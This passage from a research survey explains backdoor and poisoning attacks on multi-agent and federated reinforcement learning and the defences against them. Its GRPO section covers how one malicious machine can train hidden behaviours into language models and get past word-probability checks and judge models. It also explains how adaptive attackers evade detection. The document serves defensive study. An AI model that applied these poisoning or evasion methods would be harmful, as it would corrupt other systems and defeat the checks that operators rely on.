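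BLAST also evaded most of the defences that Fang and colleagues tried. Two of these analyse the network's internal activity to find poisoned samples, but neither could separate them from clean ones. Another, BIRD, searches for an input that causes a sudden drop in reward, but detected only two of the nine StarCraft models. Fang and colleagues attribute this to BLAST's delay, since the harmful actions begin only after the trigger is complete.

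### Searching for the trigger and retraining

Fine-tuning on normal games fails because those games rarely contain the trigger, so a defender could try to find the trigger first. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for two-player games by training an opponent against the suspect agent, whose policy stays fixed. The opponent gets more reward when the suspect does badly. It acts for 10 to 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for 50. If the suspect falls over or gets abnormally low reward during the pause, the opponent has found a likely trigger.

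The defender then collects matches in which the suspect agent failed, works out better actions for those situations, and retrains the agent on these corrected matches together with normal ones. In every game tested, this worked better than Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning with the same amount of data.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of body and game, and classified all of them correctly. A single search for a trigger often fails, so the defender has to repeat it from different starting conditions. In the hardest case, a search succeeded 11.6% of the time, so 25 independent searches would have about a 95% chance of finding a trigger. A successful search typically took two to three hours on one graphics card, and retraining took about two more hours.

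A failed search by PolicyCleanse doesn't prove that an agent is clean. The method raised no false alarms among 50 clean agents in a game, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. To use it, the defender also needs access to the environment and the agent's rewards.

### Removing the trigger from what the agent sees

In 2022, Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method requires no retraining and projects each observation onto a safe subspace before the policy acts on it. The safe subspace contains the directions in which observations vary during normal operation.

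Suppose a warehouse robot's sensors report its position along an aisle, its position across the aisle, and its height, which is always 0. The attacker's trigger adds 3 to the height, so the observation (4, 2, 0) becomes (4, 2, 3). The projection P sets the height back to 0, and the policy acts as if there had been no trigger. More generally, if the true observation s lies in the safe subspace and the trigger f is perpendicular to it,

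P(s + f) = s

and the trigger disappears however cleverly the attacker has designed it.

The protection depends on f being perpendicular. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a later defence of this kind for radio networks, states this assumption explicitly and also limits the average size of the triggered observations. In its tests, as few as eight clean states were enough for full recovery. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), on an attack against agents that learn separately, also assumes that triggers lie outside the safe subspace.

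The triggers in the multi-agent experiments above may well break this assumption, because opponents sometimes stand still in normal play and enemy units move about constantly. If such behaviour produces observations inside the safe subspace, the projection leaves them unchanged. Yu and colleagues also note that Bharti and co-authors' method supports only single agents.

Projection can also remove information the agent needs. When Yu and colleagues tried the method on the video game Breakout, it raised the score with the trigger from 33.1 to 220.7, but lowered the score without the trigger from 445.3 to 212.2. Scores without the trigger also fell sharply in two other games. Yu and colleagues developed a competing defence, and their results differ from the full recovery that *ORAN-DEFEND* reports in a very different setting.

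### Correcting actions during operation

Like *PolicyGuard* (2026), Yu and colleagues' own defence, BehaviorGuard, works while the agents are operating. It relies on the idea that a backdoor shifts the probabilities a policy gives to its actions, and it doesn't look for the trigger.

The defender first records the policy in clean operation and calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. At every later step, the defender compares the current probabilities pₖ with these values:

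drift = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Suppose a robot normally brakes with probability 0.3 and drives on with probability 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The drift is 0.36 if the probabilities shift to 0.33 and 0.67, and 16 if they shift to 0.5 and 0.5.

A step counts as suspicious if its drift is higher than 95% of the values from clean operation. After five suspicious steps in a row, the guard begins replacing the agent's actions, each with probability one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. Successive situations in a game are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster, and five in a row occur more often than the roughly three times in ten million expected if steps were independent.

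With several agents, each agent's action probabilities also change in response to the others' behaviour. Yu and colleagues therefore add a measure of how abruptly the pattern of drift changes. In a cooperative team, the guard can respond to an alarm by correcting every member's actions, because one agent's behaviour may have disrupted the rest. In a competitive game, it corrects only the victim's actions.

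The table compares win rates under the BACKDOORL and MARNet attacks. SHINE is an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the policy.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, retraining | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner and blocker | 48.7% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
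| Race, four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 82.6% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost performance, although SHINE did about as well in three of the five tasks. BehaviorGuard's advantage was larger in a cooperative team against a trigger similar to BLAST's, which was spread over several steps. There it recovered 95% of the loss, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD. Three researchers worked on both BehaviorGuard and BLAST, so an independent test would be useful.

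It is unclear how the drift formula applies to the competitive games, since it requires a list of separate actions and the games use continuous joint movements. Yu and colleagues report results for these games but list continuous actions as future work. It is also surprising that the most common action at a given time step is a good replacement, since the game may be in a different state at that step each time.

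Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes in each of the three competitive games. When set to flag 1% of clean episodes, it caught between 88% and 92% of the triggered ones. If triggers are rare, most alarms may still be false. For example, if the trigger appeared in one game in 1,000, then over 100,000 games the detector would flag about 90 triggered games and about 1,000 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be correct. False alarms seem to do little harm, however, because the guard replaces only some actions. With the guard on and no trigger, win rates in all five tasks stayed within 2.3 percentage points of normal.

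The guard also takes little time to run, at least for single agents playing video games. Running 1,000 episodes took 16.2 minutes with the guard and 13.8 minutes without it, after 18.8 minutes of calibration. SHINE needed 6.75 hours in total, and BIRD 1.3 hours. Yu and colleagues give no times for teams, where the guard has to score every agent. They say the defender may need to recalibrate the guard when opponents or policies change. Each calibration requires runs that contain no trigger.

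### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks designed without the defence in mind. Guo and colleagues also tested PolicyCleanse against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker made the triggered agent fail more slowly and adjusted the speed until PolicyCleanse no longer found a trigger. After 10 to 13 rounds of adjustment, the backdoor escaped detection in all four games.

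Avoiding detection made the attack weaker. Its effectiveness fell by more than 19.6% in every game, and in three of the four the agent failed hardly more often than a clean one. The agent also took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which would give a human operator more time to step in. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers would have little reason to use this version. But they tested only one agent per game and one way of avoiding detection, and they accept that other attacks might avoid detection without becoming weaker.

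Projection has a different weakness in that it doesn't protect against triggers inside the safe subspace. It removes any trigger outside that subspace, so the obvious response for an attacker who knows about the defense is to choose one inside it.

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift for future work. Such an attacker can't make triggered behaviour identical to normal behaviour, because the backdoor would then do no harm. But BehaviorGuard compares each step with average behaviour, not with the right action for the situation. Retreating is common in StarCraft, for example, so a soldier that retreats at the wrong moment may show little drift. BehaviorGuard did well against an attack similar to BLAST, in which the backdoored agent does its damage largely by moving away, but that attacker didn't try to keep the action probabilities normal.

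## Shared training, language models and evidence from real use

When agents share what they learn, a compromised agent can corrupt the policies of agents it never encounters. Depending on the system, agents exchange value estimates, policies or written answers, and each learns partly from what the others send. The damage from one false contribution depends largely on how the system combines the agents' contributions.

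### Combining updates when some may be false

Suppose five agents propose changes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 to the same parameter. The mean is 20.8, so one false proposal makes the change about twenty times too large. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.

A Byzantine agent is one that may send anything, including different things to different neighbours. The table shows the result of applying four rules to the five proposals, and how many Byzantine agents each rule can withstand in a group of n.

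| Rule | Method | Result | Byzantine agents withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all proposals | 20.8 | None |
| Median | Take the middle value | 1 | Fewer than n/2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the H highest and H lowest, average the rest (here H = 1) | 1 | Up to H, if H is less than n/2 |
| Krum | Pick the proposal closest to most of the others | 1 | Fewer than n/2 − 1 |

The median fails once false proposals are in the majority. If the proposals are 1, 1, 100, 100 and 100, the median is 100. A single attacker can also shift the median when honest agents disagree. If they propose 1, 2, 8 and 9, the attacker can place the median anywhere from 2 to 8.

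The median also discards the 100 if it comes from an honest robot that has found a much better route. With many parameters, the median can discard every agent's update, even when all of them are good. Three honest agents that have each learned something different might propose (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The mean is (1, 1, 1), but the median of each parameter is 0, so nothing the agents learned is kept.

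### One agent that ignores its neighbours

Some teams of agents learn without a central server. Each agent receives a private reward, and the team is trained to maximise the average reward. The agents estimate the team's reward and the value of each state, send the parameters of these estimates to their neighbours, and replace their parameters with an average of those they receive. The estimates gradually converge without the agents sharing their rewards.

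*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that one agent can take over a consensus-based team just by skipping the averaging step. The agent learns only from its own reward and keeps sending out the resulting estimates.

For example, suppose four honest agents start with an estimate of 0 and the attacker with 10. If everyone averaged, all five would agree on 2 after one round, but if the attacker stays at 10, the honest agents move to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and reach 8.93 after ten rounds. The honest agents also adjust their estimates to their own rewards, but the algorithm makes these adjustments smaller over time while the averaging stays equally strong, so in the long run their estimates approach the attacker's.

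Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta prove that when estimates are weighted sums of known features, all agents end up with the estimates that fit the attacker's reward, and their policies settle at a local maximum of the attacker's objective. The attacker doesn't have to send any false numbers, so a check for implausible values may find nothing.

They also tested the attack with neural networks. Five agents moved around a 6 × 6 grid, and each lost reward for its distance from its own goal and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attack, all five reached their goals. With the attack, only the attacker did. The attacker's reward didn't depend on whether the others reached their goals, so it gave them no incentive to go there. The paper shows these results as curves and example positions, and doesn't state how many times the researchers repeated the training.

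### Consensus that tolerates some attackers

A natural defence is for each agent to use a trimmed mean of its neighbours' parameters. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that an attacker can still do damage by choosing parameters that are individually normal but harmful in combination.

Suppose a state's value is the sum of two parameters. Two neighbours send (1, 0) and two send (0, 1), so all four give the state a value of 1. An attacker sends (1, 1). Dropping the highest and lowest number for each parameter and averaging the rest gives 2/3 for both, so the state's value rises to 1.33.

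Figura, Lin and colleagues avoid this by first converting each neighbour's parameters into a single number for the current state, then trimming those numbers. In a simplified example, the agent compares the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, drops the 2 and one of the 1s, and gets 1. The attacker can send as many parameters as before, but can influence only one number at a time.

The guarantee requires that each honest agent has at most H Byzantine neighbours and that the network is (2H + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. Five agents that all communicate with each other form a 3-robust network, which is just enough for H = 1. A fully connected network needs at least 4H + 1 agents, so the guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of them are Byzantine.

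Under these conditions, the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum for their team, provided that the attackers' behaviour eventually stabilises. The team may still do worse than it would have without the attackers, who can block an aisle or cause a collision. Trimming can also remove honest information. If the true rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100, the team's average is 20.8, but a trimmed mean gives 1.

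Removing the attackers' influence completely would be much harder. Figura, Lin and colleagues cite a result that doing so requires the number of reliable machines (here, honest agents) to grow with the number of attackers multiplied by the number of shared parameters. One attacker and a network with 10,000 parameters would require on the order of 10,000 honest agents.

### Federated learning through a server

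In federated reinforcement learning, agents practise the same task in separate copies of the environment. After a few training steps, each agent sends its policy to a server but keeps its raw records private. The server averages the policies and returns the result to every agent. The agents don't affect each other's environments, so this is not a Markov game, but one agent's false rewards can still affect the others through the averaged policy.

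Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who falsifies the rewards of one agent. The attacker sees only that agent's experience and the shared policy, and doesn't know the rules of the environment. The false rewards are

r̂ = r − ε ∇J / ‖∇J‖

Here r is the sequence of true rewards and J is the agent's true objective. The fraction is a step of length 1 in the direction that raises J fastest, so the attacker moves the rewards the opposite way. In this formula, ε is the size of the change, not the share of altered records.

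The compromised agent trains two critics, networks that estimate the value of each state. It sends the server a public critic trained on the false rewards and keeps a private one trained on the true rewards, which the attacker uses to work out which changes do the most damage. The private critic helps because the agents restart from the server's models every round, after only five local steps. These restarts made Sun and colleagues' attack on single learners much less effective when it was adapted to this setting.

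Ma, Etesami and Rathi ran 200 rounds of training on several simulated control tasks and averaged each result over five runs. With ε = 1, one compromised agent could noticeably lower the shared policy's reward in groups of up to three or four, depending on the task. In the pole-balancing task, the attack failed with five agents. Success depended on the proportion of agents compromised, since in that task an attacker who controlled a quarter of the agents succeeded in groups of every size tested, from 4 to 100.

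With ε = 100, a single agent could harm a group of 100, but this attack is much less subtle. If the changes are spread evenly over a 300-step episode, ε = 1 shifts each reward by about 0.06 and ε = 100 by about 5.8. The true reward in pole balancing is never more than 1 per step, so anyone looking at the rewards would notice. The server cannot make this check, the simplest one available, because federated learning keeps the rewards private, which is part of its appeal.

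They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, even an attack in a single round can lower the group's performance. The largest drop the theorem covers shrinks with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the group cuts it to a quarter. Choi and colleagues report the opposite for teams with a shared value function, which spreads the effect of one agent's false rewards, whereas averaging dilutes it.

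As a defence, the server can test each policy for ten episodes and weight it by its average reward. If a clean policy scores 180 and a poisoned one 20, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. In groups of two with one compromised member, this reduced the damage in three simpler tasks but failed in Half Cheetah, a task about controlling a running robot. The formula may have contributed to the failure, because average rewards in that task can be negative. Scores of 100 and −50 would give weights of 2 and −1. The server also needs access to the environment to run the test, and the test wouldn't catch a backdoor.

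Other methods have formal guarantees. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, prove that their method converges if fewer than half of the agents fail or attack. Ganesh et al. (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, also allow f attackers among N agents as long as f is less than N/2. To come within a distance a of the best result, the amount of data needed is of order

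(1 / (N a²)) × (1 + f² / N)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 agents, 10 attackers double the amount and 49 raise it about 25-fold. That is still only a quarter of what the formula gives for one honest agent learning alone.

Byzantine agents may do anything, so a proof that covers them also covers carefully designed attacks, if its other assumptions hold. Ma, Etesami and Rathi nevertheless dismiss Byzantine failures as weak compared with such attacks. Testing a defence only against simple failures gives no such guarantee. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, report that existing Byzantine-robust methods for federated reinforcement learning fail against their new attack. It changes the direction of the combined update so that training heads towards a different policy, whereas earlier attacks tried to change the update's size as much as possible.

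### A backdoor in several pieces

Agents can also exchange policies directly. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) propose Co-Trojan, which splits a backdoor among several malicious agents. Each malicious agent's policy responds to only one part of the trigger. The honest agents assemble the full backdoor when they average the action probabilities of all the policies they receive.

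Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze. An attacker who trains with an imaginary obstacle across the shortest path learns an obvious detour, so other agents might reject its policy. Two attackers who each train with half of the obstacle can still get past their half, so their policies look nearly normal. An honest agent that combines both policies learns to avoid the shortest path, even though nothing blocks it. This example is ordinary poisoning, because the agent takes the detour without any trigger.

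They prove that the combined policy differs from the attacker's intended one by at most 2LB, where L measures how sharply the policy responds to changes in its observations and B limits the size of observations containing the trigger. This guarantee is weak because two sets of action probabilities can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound is uninformative if L × B is 1 or more. The calculation also averages only policies that contain part of the backdoor. Suppose two of ten agents are malicious and both always take a bad action when they see the full trigger, while the honest policies never do. The average of all ten policies then takes the bad action only 20% of the time when the trigger appears.

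When the trigger appeared, Co-Trojan lowered scores in the video games Breakout and Seaquest about as much as a backdoor planted by one attacker did. The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't state how many agents were malicious. Gao and colleagues didn't test any defence, so their claim that the attack is harder to detect remains untested. Taking the median of the action probabilities instead of the mean should block the attack as long as malicious agents are in the minority. Projection onto the safe subspace might also work.

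### Language models that learn from each other's answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program usually gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer and format are correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

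Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If 3 of 12 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

Several machines can share the work of training language models with GRPO by exchanging the models' answers, which takes far less communication than exchanging whole models. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows that this also lets an attacker who controls one machine train unwanted behaviour into the models on the others. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word in an answer, so if a correct answer contains a harmful sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too.

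The effect depends on the share p of the group's answers that are poisoned. If poisoned answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and their combined influence is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This influence is greatest at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.2 it is still 80% of the maximum. As honest machines give more correct answers, the advantage of the poisoned ones shrinks. If every answer earns the same reward, none has a positive advantage, so that question does not help the attack.

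Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In horizontal sharing, every machine contributes some answers to each question. In vertical sharing, each machine writes all the answers to its own questions, so an attacker also controls the answers that the poisoned ones are compared with. Reducing the attacker's share of the machines eventually stopped a horizontal attack but made little difference to a vertical one.

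In the main experiments, one of four machines was malicious. The machines trained small models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds, using 32 questions per round and 12 answers per question. The results are averages over five runs. The table gives the percentage of the honest models' answers that showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour taught | Without a defence | Word-probability check | Judge model |
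|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% within about 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Loading the attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Getting one simple calculation wrong | About 90% | Not stopped | Learned at first, unlearned after round 50 |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. Hiding the correct answers from the machines didn't prevent them, because the attacker could generate several answers and use the most common one.

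The first defence checks whether each word in a received answer is among the 50 to which the honest machine's own model gives the highest probability at that point. It works only if all machines have the same model. It doesn't stop long answers, which the attacker gets from the model itself. It also doesn't stop the wrong calculation, probably because the wrong digit is still among the 50 most likely.

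The second defence has another language model judge each answer and sets the reward to 0 if the judge finds something malicious. The table shows the share of answers that different judges accepted.

| Judge | Wrong calculations accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Good answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, without written reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
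| 32 billion | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The training experiments used a judge with 14 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning. It caught nearly all the poisoned answers but also rejected a quarter of the good ones. The largest judge missed more than a third of the irrelevant phrases. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models mainly check whether the mathematics is right.

The honest models learned the wrong calculation even though the judge accepted only 1.54% of such answers. One possible reason is that a rare success gets a large advantage. If one of 12 poisoned answers passes and the other 11 receive 0, the passing answer's advantage is 3.3. At this acceptance rate, about 17% of fully poisoned groups would contain an answer that passes. The attacker writes eight groups per round, so on average more than one group per round would contain such an answer.

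Blagoev and colleagues found that one defence failed against the wrong calculation and the other took 50 rounds to work, although they claim in their abstract that the defences prevent every attack except the one that makes answers longer. They suggest a length limit to counter that attack. If all machines had the same model and shared their random numbers, they could also reproduce each other's answers exactly and reject any that didn't match, but the researchers didn't build this system.

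Other simple defences failed. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had little effect on the attack and slowed normal learning. When the models judged answers themselves, they learned to accept everything, because training rewarded them for solving problems and not for spotting attacks. Text answers have no median, and discarding answers with unusual rewards would remove the rare correct answers that a weak model learns from. None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the defences, so an attacker who designed answers to fool the judge might do better.

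### Incidents and threat catalogues

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone poisoning the policies of a multi-agent reinforcement learning system in real use. All the attacks described so far, including the one on the ride-sharing fleet, took place in experiments.

Ma, Etesami and Rathi mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that a small group of Twitter users led into making racist and misogynistic remarks in 2016. The case shows that people will deliberately feed bad input to a system that learns from the public. But Tay was a single chatbot, and it isn't clear that it learned from rewards, so the case is weak evidence about groups of reinforcement learners. Ma, Etesami and Rathi also warn that fake clicks and reviews can mislead recommendation systems.

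The lack of known incidents is not strong evidence of safety either. Successful poisoning can look like an ordinary training failure, and attackers would gain little from most systems. In late 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning for language models, but no active system that paid its participants. Payment would give people a reason to submit bad work, and competition between projects could give people a reason to sabotage a rival.

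Official catalogues treat poisoning as a general threat to machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers poisoned data and poisoned models, including compromised participants who send harmful updates to a federated server. It also warns that determined attackers can get around Byzantine-robust aggregation. MITRE ATLAS, a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for poisoned training data and includes Tay among its case studies. Both catalogues help defenders plan, but don't indicate how likely an attack on a group of reinforcement learners is. Research surveys are more specific, but some, such as Standen and colleagues', leave out attacks during training.

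### Whether attackers can get access to training

Andam and co-authors (2025) object that attackers often have no realistic way to interfere with training. This is a serious objection to many of the experiments. If a company trains warehouse robots in its own simulator, on its own computers, an attacker would have to break in or have help from an employee to change rewards or observations.

One reply is that attackers need less knowledge than the early studies assumed. The attacker in the federated experiments doesn't know the rules of the environment or see the other agents' data. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that an attacker who doesn't know how single learners work can lead them to various target policies with limited changes to their rewards. This answers only part of the objection, since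 the attacker must still be able to change the rewards.

Attackers don't have to break into a system with open participation, because it is designed to learn from what participants send. Ma, Etesami and Rathi give the example of someone who buys an internet-connected device, joins a federated system and feeds false signals to the device's sensors. In decentralised GRPO, any participant can submit poisoned answers.

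Open participation also weakens the defences, most of which assume that attackers are a minority. If joining costs little, one person can register many machines. In a network of 100 honest machines, an attacker who added 34 would control about a quarter of the total, the share used in the main GRPO experiments. Adding another 66 would bring the attacker's share to half, and the guarantees for median and Byzantine-robust federated methods would no longer hold. An operator can make this harder by verifying identities, charging a deposit or limiting how much each participant contributes, but each measure makes the system less open.
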